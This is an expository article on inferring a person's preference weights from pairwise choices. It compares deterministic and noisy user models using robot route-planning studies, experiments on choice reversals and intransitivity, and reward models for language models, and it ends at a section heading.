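# Deterministic and noisy user models in learning preferences from pairwise choices

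## How a system learns weights from pairwise choices

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from the choices they make. In its most common form, a system shows the person pairs of options, records which one they pick from each pair, and uses the answers to predict what they would pick elsewhere. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) traces the search for a winner among pairwise comparisons back to Condorcet and Borda in the 1780s. Engineers now use the same kind of comparison to set the objectives of robots and language models. Every such system depends on an assumption about how a person's wants turn into choices, and that assumption affects the objective it learns.

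Suppose the user of a factory delivery robot dislikes having it drive through a certain zone, perhaps because people walk there. The robot can cross the zone or take a detour that is Δ seconds longer. Let *w* be the delay, in seconds, that the user considers as bad as crossing the zone. A user who always picks the option they consider less bad takes the detour exactly when *w* exceeds Δ. Suppose *w* lies between 0 and 100 and is actually 30. The user then chooses the detour when it is 20 seconds longer, but lets the robot cross when it is 40 seconds longer. The learning system is given the length of each detour and the user's choice, but not the value of *w*.

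The example simplifies a problem from *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction* by Wilde and Kulić. They define the weight of a rule as the smallest time saving for which the user would let the robot break it. On one of their factory maps, the route that follows every rule takes 62 seconds, and a route through an area of avoidance takes 46. If a user accepts the faster route and chooses whichever route has the lower sum of travel time and penalties, the total penalty they attach to that crossing is at most 16 seconds.

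### Several features at once

Real tasks involve more than one zone. A *feature* is a measurable property of an option, such as the number of times a route enters a zone, its travel time, or the distance an autonomous car keeps from the car ahead. A *weight* is the importance of a feature. A *cost function* multiplies the amount of each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

c(P) = w₁φ₁(P) + w₂φ₂(P) + … + w_dφ_d(P)

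Here φ₁(P) is the amount of the first feature in option P, and so on for all *d* features. Lower cost is better. Many papers write the same function as a reward or utility, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. A weight can also be negative, as in the factory maps of *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2019), where driving in the right direction along a road the user has drawn lowers the cost of a route.

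The robot example has two features, crossing the zone and extra seconds. It fixes the weight of a second at 1, so *w* is measured in seconds. If no weight is fixed in advance, doubling all the weights doubles every cost but doesn't change the order of the options, so which option has the lower cost depends only on the ratios between the weights.

A *query* is a pair of options, P and Q, shown to a person who picks one. Someone who follows the cost function picks P when c(P) is below c(Q), which is the same as saying that

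w₁(φ₁(P) − φ₁(Q)) + … + w_d(φ_d(P) − φ_d(Q)) < 0.

Only the differences between the two options enter this sum. Wilde and Kulić give a small case with two zones. One route crosses both zones and takes 4 units of time, so it costs w₁ + w₂ + 4. Another crosses only the first zone and takes 6 units, so it costs w₁ + 6. The first zone's weight cancels, so the learner can infer nothing about w₁. If a user who chooses by cost prefers the slower route, w₂ is at least 2. If the slower route instead avoids both zones and takes 8 units, the user's choice is evidence about whether w₁ + w₂ is above or below 4. The learner would need another query to tell how that total divides between the zones.

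The learner also gets nothing beyond the choice. A user with a weight of 30 and a user with a weight of 90 give the same answer when faced with a 20-second detour. One answer to a two-way question holds at most one bit. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues criticize the standard method because a strict choice carries no information on how much the person prefers the chosen option, and they replace the two-way choice with a slider. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) links the small amount of information in each answer to a known failure, in which the learner attributes reward to features unrelated to what the person wanted.

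The weighted sum is a simplification, but it is still in use. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), for example, models a user's reward as a linear combination of features of the robot's behaviour. Other systems compute the score with a neural network, without a list of named features. The comparison works the same way in both cases, because the person's choice is evidence only of which option has the higher score.

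### Why systems ask for comparisons

*Stated weights* are the importance a person says each feature has, or implies by the rules they write down. *Hidden weights* are the weights that the learner assumes lie behind the person's choices and tries to recover. The two can differ widely, so asking the user for the weights may not give the ones that fit their choices. If the robot takes the marking literally, a user who marks the zone on a map as forbidden has stated a weight of 100, the top of the range in the example, but their choices may fit a weight of 30. The factory system of Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues starts from the literal reading. It first plans a route that breaks none of the user's rules, then offers faster routes that break some of them, and learns from the answers which rules the user would relax and for how much saved time.

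The usual argument for this procedure is that people find it hard to supply weights. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) write that asking for weights is "unintuitive and possibly challenging", and that factory operators may have little sense of how a rule will affect the robot's routes. A weight is an input to a route planner, so its effects are visible only after the planner has run. Users can see those effects when they compare two finished routes.

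A person can also demonstrate the behaviour, but this can be hard. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, note that people struggle to demonstrate the motion of a robot arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and to say how much numerical reward a motion deserves. To compare two attempts, a person only has to recognise the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had contractors compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers found comparisons easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and as useful for learning.

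Ratings also lack a fixed reference point. A score of 7 out of 10 depends on what the rater has in mind as a 5, which may change as the system improves, whereas a comparison shows the user the baseline. According to Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, the reason to show two options rather than five is that choosing among many alternatives is more work for the user.

The evidence on how badly people report their own weights is less settled than the robotics papers suggest. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to choose between homes or films described by nine attributes and then report the weights they had used. The average correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to the choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, found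 weaker average correlations, from 0.34 to 0.54, when people chose between hypothetical schools. Both results concern relative importance. A correlation does not change if every report is too high by the same factor, so even a high correlation would not show that a user could give the route planner the number of seconds it needs, such as 30 rather than 60.

### Where such learning is used

Most of the examples above come from robot motion. Sadigh and colleagues tested their method on autonomous driving in simulation and then with human users. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, adds household robots and lower-body exoskeletons.

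In commerce, the options are products, such as those returned by a search, and the features are attributes like price or size. Market researchers have long estimated the weights of such attributes with choice-based conjoint surveys, in which people choose repeatedly between made-up alternatives whose attributes vary systematically. When Cash and Oppenheimer used the technique for their schools, each participant made 14 choices, each among three schools described by seven attributes, and software converted those choices into a percentage weight for every attribute. Researchers have also applied the technique to medicine, transport and electoral politics.

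For language models, developers collect people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. They fit a *reward model* (a network that gives each answer a score) to those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model has no short list of readable weights, but it is fitted using the same kind of assumption about how people choose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) lists the driving study by Sadigh and colleagues alongside 2022 papers on language models by Ouyang, Bai, Glaese and their co-authors as work that shares one standard choice rule.

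### The user model

A learner can infer weights from a person's answers only if it assumes something about how weights produce answers. This assumption, called the *user model*, gives the probability that the person picks P for any weights and any query. The common way to fit a reward function is to find the one that makes the recorded choices most probable, and Knox and colleagues observe that this calculation is undefined until someone specifies those probabilities.

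User models fall into two main families. In a deterministic model, the person always picks the option with the lower cost. A noisy model gives the other option some probability too.

The same answer can lead to different beliefs about *w* under different user models. Suppose that the learner begins with every *w* between 0 and 100 equally likely, offers a detour of 50 seconds, and sees the user let the robot cross. Under the deterministic model, *w* is at most 50. Under a noisy model in which people pick the lower-cost option 80 per cent of the time, whatever the options, the lower half of the range has a probability of 0.8 and the upper half 0.2. Under another noisy model, in which people make mistakes mainly when the two costs are close, a weight of 55 is nearly as likely as one of 45, and a weight of 95 is almost ruled out.

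With a true weight of 30, all of those beliefs favour the correct half of the range. They differ more if the user, while distracted, sends the robot on the 50-second detour. The deterministic learner then rules out every weight below 50, including the true one, and no later answer can return it to the feasible set (the weights that agree with every answer so far). The learner that allows for 20 per cent errors lowers its belief in the bottom half of the range to 0.2 and can recover from the mistake.

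Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, give two reasons why a person may not follow the deterministic model exactly. The person may care about a feature that the cost function leaves out, or may be unsure when the two routes are similar. Their 2019 paper describes a warehouse operator whose preferences change with the day of the week. If the cost function has no feature for the day, the operator's choices will look erratic to the learner even though they are consistent.

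A user model also specifies what people compare, which can matter as much as the amount of noise. Knox and colleagues describe two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for a crash that has not yet happened. In the second, it avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. If people judge a clip only by the reward collected during it, they should prefer the first, because the scrape carries a penalty and the crash would come after the clip ends. If they judge by how far the driving falls short of the best available, they should prefer the second, as the researchers suspect most readers do. A learner that assumes the first kind of judgement but sees someone choose the second clip will tend to conclude that scraping a wall is not so bad.

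Users' beliefs raise a similar difficulty. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes a case where two people share a goal but disagree about how the robot can best reach it, so they answer the same queries differently. A learner whose user model represents those beliefs recovers the same reward function from both. Without such a model, the learner can infer the wrong weight. Suppose the delivery robot's user thinks the detour adds 20 seconds when it adds 50. If their weight *w* is 30, they sensibly choose the detour, but a deterministic learner that assumes they know the true time concludes that *w* is above 50. Repeating the query will not help while the user keeps the mistaken belief.

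How accurate a user model must be therefore matters in practice. Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small biases in behaviour, chosen to do as much damage as possible, can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the user model. Which result is the better guide in practice depends on how people's choices depart from the cost function the learner has assumed.

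## How far people's choices depart from their stated weights

A person's choice can disagree with their stated weights for at least three reasons. They may have stated the wrong weights, they may have made a momentary error when choosing, or the cost function may leave out something they care about.

This user's marking on the map represents a weight of 100 seconds, but their choices fit a weight of 30. The choices are consistent with one another and conflict only with the marking, so the stated weight needs correcting.

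A momentary error does not change the user's hidden weight. Suppose the same user, while distracted, sends the robot through the zone instead of on a 20-second detour. They would probably choose the detour if offered the same pair the next day, so the learner should put little trust in the first answer.

A feature missing from the model can make careful answers look erratic, as with the warehouse operator whose preferences changed with the day of the week. If the delivery zone fills with people every afternoon, the user may accept a 50-second detour in the afternoon and refuse it in the morning. No single weight fits both answers, although neither is a mistake.

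The learner cannot tell from one surprising answer which of these has happened, but repeated queries can help. A user who misstated the weight will switch from the detour to the crossing at about 30 seconds every time. A user who makes passing errors will answer the same query differently even in the same circumstances. The afternoon crowd will also make the answers vary, but a learner that records the time of each answer can find the pattern.

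Repeating a query does not reveal every missing feature. A user who dislikes having the robot pass the break room will always refuse a 20-second detour past it but always accept one of the same length elsewhere. The learner can detect this only by comparing answers to different queries that look the same in the features it records.

People also change their minds. After seeing a few routes, the user may decide that the zone matters less than they thought and answer accordingly from then on. The answers before the change are then consistent with one another, as are the answers after it, whereas passing errors are scattered throughout.

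These tests require more answers than most researchers collect. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) note in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that researchers surveying moral preferences for AI systems almost always question each participant only once.

### Rules drawn on a factory map

In 2020 Wilde and colleagues published a user study of their factory system with 31 participants, 24 of them from the engineering faculty at the University of Waterloo. Ten had used the system once before. Each participant drew traffic rules on a map of a simulated factory, adapted from a real one, with pedestrian areas, loading docks, storage and an assembly line. The rules could be roads with a direction of travel, areas for the robot to avoid, or zones with a reduced speed. The researchers told participants that the robot could navigate safely without any rules. Participants drew between 10 and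 38 rules, with a median of 21, and did not give numbers for how important the rules were.

Each participant then compared up to 20 pairs of routes. The screen showed both routes on the map, how long each would take, and which avoidance, speed or direction rules each would break. The system started with the route that broke no rules, kept whichever route the participant preferred, and paired it with a new alternative when the same delivery task came up again.

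All but one of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative. Participants chose the alternative in 44 per cent of queries, and in 62 per cent of the tasks they saw, they rejected the route that followed their own rules at least once.

The researchers measured the effect on the robot by dividing the average duration of its routes under a participant's rules by the average duration with no rules. For the tasks in the study, this *time ratio* fell from 1.81 before the comparisons to 1.55 after them. Participants might have accepted even faster routes. Many sets of weights remained feasible after 20 queries, and the researchers used the set with the highest total, which gives the strictest rules consistent with the participant's answers.

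It is harder to tell how much of this drop reflects mistakes by the participants, because the starting ratio depends on the system treating a drawn rule as close to absolute. The instructions described the rules as "meant to guide the robot's behavior", so a participant could have drawn an area of avoidance while thinking that the robot should cross it to save a minute. By accepting a faster route, that participant would have corrected the system's interpretation of the rule without changing their own view of it.

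Wilde and colleagues instead take the acceptances as strong evidence that users are unaware of the impact of their rules. They found that participants who drew more rules rejected the initial route in a larger share of tasks (correlation 0.51). The relationship disappeared among the ten repeat users, as it would if experience had taught them what their rules would do, but ten people are too few to show that a moderate correlation is absent. More rules also tend to make the initial route slower, so participants who drew many would see alternatives that saved more time, and would have more reason to accept them even if they had foreseen the delay.

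The researchers also report that the people whose rules slowed the robot most gained most from the comparisons. The correlation between the initial time ratio and the change in it was −0.88. This adds little to the fact that the ratios became more alike, with their standard deviation falling from 0.43 to 0.22. Given those standard deviations, the correlation would be between about −0.86 and −0.89 for any correlation between initial and final ratios from 0 to 0.8.

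Four of the 31 participants gave answers that no set of weights could satisfy. These contradictions could appear only when the system combined answers about different delivery tasks, because it stopped asking about each task once all the remaining weights led to the same route.

At least four people departed from the assumed cost function, and there may have been more, because a mistaken choice can go undetected. In the delivery robot example, suppose a user with a weight of 30 mistakenly accepts a 50-second detour. The learner infers that the weight is above 50 and next offers a 75-second detour, which the user correctly refuses. The learner now places the weight between 50 and 75. The two answers are compatible, so nothing reveals the mistake or prompts the learner to offer the 50-second detour again.

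The four contradictions could also have causes other than error. Almost half of the participants said they wanted to change their rules during the comparisons. Someone who decided halfway through that a speed limit was pointless might sincerely give answers that contradicted their earlier ones. The system never repeated a query within a task, so the researchers could not tell whether a contradiction came from a change of mind, a passing error, or a feature missing from the cost function.

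### How well people know their own weights

The factory participants rated how well they had specified the robot's behaviour after drawing the rules, after the comparisons and again after steering the robot themselves. The average stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10, although nearly all of them had meanwhile chosen routes that departed from their rules. The ratings did reflect this to some extent, as participants with more constraints tended to rate themselves lower after the comparisons (correlation −0.65).

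Nobody in that study stated a numerical weight, so it cannot show how closely people's choices would have matched their stated weights. Psychologists have asked people for numerical weights, and both Morris and colleagues and Cash and Oppenheimer found correlations between reported and fitted weights. But those correlations don't show how well a person's own stated weights would predict their choices.

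*Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* compares how well people's judgments can be reproduced from the weights they stated and from weights derived from those judgments by regression. The regression weights were more accurate, but they have a built-in advantage because regression selects the weights that best fit the judgments, while people have to state theirs without doing that calculation.

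The researchers also grouped people by how much the importance they gave one feature depended on the others. Among people whose own account amounted to a plain weighted sum, predictions from the stated weights correlated highly with those from the regression, so these people could describe their policy well enough to be useful. A user who thinks that a zone matters only when the robot is moving fast will find it harder to express this as one weight per feature, and any resulting mismatch is partly due to how the system asks the question.

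The numbers people give can also differ from their choices in a consistent direction. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein describe three experiments in which people chose between two bets and later made a separate bid for each. One bet in every pair offered a better chance of winning, and the other offered a larger prize. People who chose the bet with the better chance often bid more for the one with the larger prize. The experimenters varied whether people were buying or selling the bets, and whether they played them for real.

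A question such as "how many seconds is it worth to keep the robot out of this zone?" resembles a bid, while a comparison of two routes is a choice. If the same effect occurs with robots, the two methods could yield different weights even for a user who answers both kinds of question with perfect consistency. Asking more questions of either kind would not remove the difference.

### How often people reverse an identical choice

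Momentary errors are easier to measure than self-knowledge, because a researcher can ask the same question again. Moscati's history *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes one of the earliest experiments to do this with money. Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, ran it at Harvard from February to May 1949 with ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Participants accepted or refused a series of gambles. If they accepted, they won a stated sum, from 2.5 cents to $5.07, when a roll of five dice beat a displayed poker hand, and lost 5 cents when it did not.

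The economic theory behind Mosteller and Nogee's experiment assumed that someone who prefers one gamble to another will prefer it again. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had argued in 1927 that such judgments fluctuate because of distraction and changes in sensitivity. Mosteller and Nogee followed Thurstone and designed their measurement to allow for inconsistency. As *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) describes, they made the same offer several times and recorded the proportion of acceptances. They looked for the offer that a person would accept half the time, and treated that person as indifferent to it.

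Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, showed people 50 pairs of gambles four times each in one session and paid out on one randomly selected choice. They excluded 11 people who seemed not to be paying attention, based on their answers to three pairs with an obviously better option. The remaining 155 gave the same answer in 80.7 per cent of comparisons between two showings of a pair, so they reversed their choice about 19 per cent of the time. Spicer and colleagues give a consistency of 89.8 per cent for an earlier experiment by Hey (2001), which used a larger version of the same set of gambles. That figure compares only successive rounds, in which answers tend to agree more.

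The researchers suspected that question order might cause some of the reversals, since people judge an option partly by what they have just seen. They showed some rounds in the same order and others in a different order. The order made no difference to consistency, which points to variation within the person. People were more consistent when the expected values of the two gambles were further apart.

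Participants also became more consistent as the session went on, but their choices came no closer to maximising expected value. They increasingly followed simple rules of thumb. Consistent answers therefore don't necessarily show that a learner's cost function is right, since people can also apply a shortcut consistently.

The reversal rate also helps to interpret the four contradictory users in the factory. Suppose every answer is equally likely to be a passing error. A reversal occurs when exactly one of two answers is wrong, so a reversal rate of 19 per cent implies an error in about 11 per cent of answers. At that rate, nine people in ten would make at least one error in 20 queries. The factory users chose between routes rather than gambles, and many of their queries may have been easier, so their error rate could be a good deal lower. But it would have to be far lower for it to be plausible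 that only four of the 31 users erred.

### Repeated moral choices

Moral choices might be steadier, because people often regard them as matters of principle. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the first experiment, the patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, number of child dependents, drinking before diagnosis, and past serious crimes. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and obesity.

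Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared once in every session of the first experiment and twice in every session of the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. Three of the six pairs had an answer that nearly everyone would agree on, and the other three were meant to divide people. After exclusions for missing answers, the analysis covered 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second.

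For each pair of patients, the researchers measured a person's *stability*, the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often. It can range from 50 to 100 per cent. On the pairs with an obvious answer, average stability was at least 99 per cent in both experiments. On the three divisive pairs in the second experiment, it was between 85.8 and 87.9 per cent. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

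Stability differs from the consistency that Spicer and colleagues measured. If a person chooses one patient eight times out of ten, their stability is 80 per cent, but two of those ten answers picked at random will differ 36 per cent of the time. A rough conversion from the averages and the spread between people suggests that two answers from the same participant differed about one time in five on the divisive kidney pairs, which is close to the rate for gambles. Boerstler and colleagues also cite work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants changed their answer to another kind of moral question, whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

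Carelessness does not seem to explain the kidney reversals. In the second experiment, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. On all three divisive pairs, participants took longer on average when they went against their usual choice than when they followed it. For one pair, the averages were 13.7 and 9.1 seconds.

How close the two patients are in score explains more of the reversals. The researchers fitted a set of weights to each participant's choices and used them to score the patients. On the divisive pairs, participants chose more consistently when their own weights put the two patients further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Noisy user models have to specify how the chance of an error depends on that distance. A person's reversal rate therefore depends on which pairs a researcher shows them.

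Boerstler and colleagues point out that a participant who alternates between two closely matched patients may be indifferent between them, in which case either choice fits a stable policy and the alternation is not an error. They add that the outcome would still matter to the patients.

The researchers also looked for changes in the policy itself. They trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Predictions matched on about 80 per cent of pairs for two models from the same person, and on about 74 per cent for models from different people. Two models from the same person can differ even if the person never changes, because each is trained on only one session. To allow for this, the researchers simulated participants who always followed a fixed list of rules. Predictions from different sessions of these simulated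 participants matched on about 88 per cent of pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues interpret the difference between 80 and 88 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. Occasional errors could also produce this difference. The simulated participants made no errors, but a real participant with fixed weights who sometimes made errors would give each session's model slightly different training data. Comparing real participants with simulated ones who make errors at the observed rate would be more informative.

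Some differences between people last even if their choices change from day to day. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) collected preferences over two weeks and found that models trained on one person's data predicted choices better than models trained on a group's.

Showing people their reversals can also help explain them. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, collected choices between hypothetical lotteries, then showed participants which of their choices were inconsistent under a standard theory of rational choice and let them reconsider. A robot could do the same with a user who accepted a long detour and refused a shorter one. If the user withdraws one answer, it was probably a slip, and if they defend both, the cost function may be missing a feature. The user might also change an answer merely to appear consistent,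 so the revised answer may be unreliable too.

### Choices that no cost function fits

Some patterns of choice conflict with every cost function, whatever its features and weights. A cost function gives each option a number, so if B costs less than A and C costs less than B, then C must cost less than A. Suppose a robot has three routes. Route A takes 60 seconds and passes 3 metres from a workbench, B takes 64 seconds and passes at 4 metres, and C takes 68 seconds and passes at 5 metres. A user who ignores time differences of less than five seconds prefers B to A and C to B, because each passes farther from the workbench. But they notice the eight-second difference between A and C, and choose A because it is faster. Their choices form a cycle, and psychologists call such preferences *intransitive*.

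In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles of this kind. He made five gambles, *a* to *e*, in which the prize fell in steps from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. The card for each gamble showed the chance as a shaded part of a disc, so that small differences were easy to overlook. He expected some people to compare neighbouring gambles by their prizes and gambles further apart in the series by their chances.

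Of 18 Harvard students, eight showed signs of intransitive choices in a preliminary session and continued to the main experiment, where they saw every pair 20 times over five weeks. The first participant chose *a* over *b* 75 per cent of the time, *b* over *c* 85 per cent, *c* over *d* 80 per cent and *d* over *e* 85 per cent, but chose *e* over *a* 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight students' majority choices were intransitive, and the departure from transitivity was statistically significant for five of them.

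Repeating each comparison helps separate cycles from ordinary noise. If a person has fixed costs and picks the lower-cost option more often than not, their majority choices will follow the order of those costs with enough repetitions, however noisy the single answers are. A stable cycle in the majority choices therefore needs another explanation.

One student told Tversky that they took the higher prize when two gambles were close and the higher probability when the gambles were far apart, which matched their choices well. When he asked whether this could lead to intransitive preferences, the student did not think so but was not sure. After he explained transitivity, the participants were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive. People can evidently know the rule they follow without knowing what it implies, much as a factory user may know which zones they marked without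 foreseeing the resulting routes.

The eight students were a selected group, and the effect depends on the options. When Tversky tested 36 other students, 13 met his criterion for a cycle with the original gambles. Only six did after he widened the steps in probability, and eight did after he narrowed the steps in the prize.

Later researchers have disputed whether the original data show intransitive preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, attribute the controversy to a statistical analysis that did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines these data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concludes that unambiguous evidence of individuals with intransitive preferences is lacking.

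A person whose ranking changes over time can make cyclic choices without ever holding intransitive preferences. Suppose someone ranks three options in the order A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but overall they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

The first participant's answers show how hard it is to rule out that a person always has some transitive ranking in mind and makes no errors. The cycle runs through five pairs, and any single ranking of the gambles can agree with it on at most four. With 20 answers to each pair, such a person would therefore follow the cycle in at most 80 of the 100 answers on average. The participant followed it in 82, an excess that chance could easily produce.

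Researchers need repeated answers both within and between sessions to distinguish changing preferences from errors. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) presented each choice twice in each of 30 sessions. If a preference stays fixed during a session, two different answers in that session must include an error. Answers that agree within each session but differ between sessions suggest that the preference changed. His model uses these answers to estimate each person's error rate on each choice problem, separately from how often that person held a transitive or an intransitive pattern of preferences.

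## The deterministic model, which treats each choice as an exact constraint

The deterministic model assumes that a person always picks the option with the lower cost. If so, each answer is an exact constraint on the hidden weights, and the learner can permanently discard all weights that conflict with it. People who reverse one choice in five violate this assumption, but the factory system still used the model with real users. Its designers defend the model on the grounds that it learns from few answers.

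### From a choice to a feasible set

The factory system measures every weight in seconds, so it scores a route P by its travel time t(P) plus a penalty for each rule the route breaks. The route planner treats the factory floor as a network of short segments, and the first feature, φ₁(P), counts the segments on which the route breaks the first rule. A route that crosses only the corner of a zone therefore gets a smaller penalty than one that runs through the middle.

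If a user who follows the model picks P over Q, then c(P) is at most c(Q). Moving the weights to one side and the times to the other gives

w₁(φ₁(P) − φ₁(Q)) + … + w_d(φ_d(P) − φ_d(Q)) ≤ t(Q) − t(P)

The weights are the only unknowns in this inequality. Those that satisfy it form a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary. With one weight the boundary is a point on a line, and with two it is a straight line across a plane. In the delivery robot example, the constraint is *w* ≤ Δ if the user lets the robot cross the zone rather than take a detour of Δ seconds, and *w* ≥ Δ if the user picks the detour.

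If no weight is fixed in advance, there is no separate time term and the right-hand side is zero. Wilde and colleagues use this form in their paper on maximum regret.

The feasible set is the overlap of all these half-spaces, within the learner's initial limits. It is always convex, so a straight line between any two feasible points stays inside it. In the example with two zones, the routes through both, through only the first and around both take 4, 6 and 8 units of time. Each weight can be anywhere from 0 to 8, so the feasible set starts as a square. If the user prefers crossing both zones to going around them, then w₁ + w₂ ≤ 4, which shrinks the set to a triangle. If the user also prefers crossing only the first zone to crossing both, then w₂ ≥ 2, which leaves a smaller triangle with corners at (0, 2), (0, 4) and (2, 2).

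In the original version, Wilde and Kulić also let users rate two routes as equally good. Such a rating requires the weights to lie exactly on the boundary, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a casual answer. If a user with a weight of 30 said that a 28-second detour was about as good as crossing, the learner would set its estimate at 28. Participants in the later user study had to pick one route.

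### Equivalence regions and when to stop

The small triangle still contains infinitely many pairs of weights, but the learner doesn't need to choose between them. Crossing only the first zone is optimal whenever w₁ is at most 2 and w₂ is at least 2, and every point in the triangle meets both conditions. Wilde and Kulić use the term *equivalence region* for a set of weights that all make the same route optimal. They treat two routes as the same if they take the same time and break each rule to the same extent.

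Once the feasible set lies inside a single region, further answers cannot change the robot's route, so the learner can stop. If the user has followed the model, their true weights are in the feasible set, so the route is best for them even though the learner has not found those weights.

Equivalence regions are convex too. If all the corners of the feasible set belong to one region, so does everything between them, so the learner only has to check the corners. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of answers, so even this can be too much work. Wilde and colleagues proved in their 2019 paper that counting the regions is #P-hard, which means no efficient method is known. In practice the software checks a limited number of corners, so it may miss a region.

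An equivalence region also depends on the delivery task. Suppose that the only way around the zone takes 40 seconds longer than crossing it. All weights below 40 then form one region and all weights above 40 form the other, so one answer is enough to choose the route, and the learner stops without determining whether *w* is 12 or 30. On another delivery, where the detour adds only 20 seconds, the robot should cross the zone if *w* is 12 and go around it if *w* is 30. A learner that stops once it can choose the route for one task may therefore not know *w* precisely enough for others.

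### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm that Wilde and Kulić published in 2018 takes a map, the user's rules, a start, a goal and a maximum number of queries as input, and works as follows.

1. Find the fastest route that breaks no rule, and use its duration as the upper limit for every weight. At that limit, breaking even one rule costs more than obeying them all.
2. Make this rule-abiding route the current favourite.
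3. Search the feasible set for weights that produce a route unlike any shown before. If there are none, stop and return the favourite.
4. Show the new route next to the favourite and ask the user to choose.
5. Add the inequality that follows from the choice, keep the chosen route as the favourite, and go back to step 3.

The robot can drive the favourite route at any point, so users can answer when it suits them.

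Step 3 of the algorithm can use different search methods, and the researchers tested two. One moves from corner to corner of the feasible set, starting from the favourite's weights. The other, the lenient method, starts from the feasible weights with the smallest total, which produce a route that follows the rules as loosely as the answers so far allow. After the second query in their simulations, the lenient method had found the better route in 27 per cent of trials and the corner search in 10 per cent; they tied in the rest. The user study used the lenient method.

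The algorithm must eventually finish, because after each choice the learner can discard at least the equivalence region of the rejected route, and a finite map has a finite number of routes. In the worst case, though, the learner would have to ask about every route, and the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the map.

For the user study, Wilde and colleagues extended the algorithm to many deliveries at once. All deliveries share one feasible set, so an answer about one can rule out routes for another. In each round, the system samples several deliveries and asks about the one where the new route would save the most time over the favourite. Because roads can have negative weights, this version also needs a limit that stops the robot from lowering its cost by driving in circles.

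### One wrong answer in the robot example

If there is only one zone and the learner can choose any detour, it can always offer the detour at the midpoint of the feasible interval, so that either answer halves the interval. The table shows seven queries for a user with a weight of 30, first without errors and then with a mistake in the first answer.

| Query | No errors: detour offered and choice | Interval left | First answer wrong: detour offered and choice | Interval left |
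|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, cross | 0–50 | 50, detour (mistake) | 50–100 |
| 2 | 25, detour | 25–50 | 75, cross | 50–75 |
| 3 | 37.5, cross | 25–37.5 | 62.5, cross | 50–62.5 |
| 4 | 31.3, cross | 25–31.3 | 56.3, cross | 50–56.3 |
| 5 | 28.1, detour | 28.1–31.3 | 53.1, cross | 50–53.1 |
| 6 | 29.7, detour | 29.7–31.3 | 51.6, cross | 50–51.6 |
| 7 | 30.5, cross | 29.7–30.5 | 50.8, cross | 50–50.8 |

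Both runs end with an interval 0.8 seconds wide, so the learner appears equally certain in each. In the second run, every correct answer after the mistake pushes the estimate towards 50, and none can bring it back to 30. The six consecutive decisions to cross are weak evidence of a mistake, since they would occur in one run out of 64 if all weights between 50 and 100 were equally likely. The deterministic model does not use this evidence, because a weight just above 50 fits all seven answers perfectly.

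The harm depends on which query the user gets wrong. If the user answers all later queries correctly, the estimate ends up at the length of the detour in that query. For this user, a mistake on the 50-second detour leaves the estimate off by 20 seconds, one on the 25-second detour leaves it off by 5, and one on the fourth query leaves it off by about 1.

If each answer is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* answers contain no error is pⁿ. For *p* = 0.9, this is about 12 per cent for 20 answers and 48 per cent for the seven answers in the table. For *p* = 0.99, it is 82 per cent for 20 answers. However, a session with one late error can still give a useful estimate.

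A mistake can be more final in the factory system, because the learner picks from a limited set of routes and does not offer a rejected one again. If a user accidentally rejects the route that suits them best, answering more queries about that delivery will not bring it back.

### Why contradictions seldom appear

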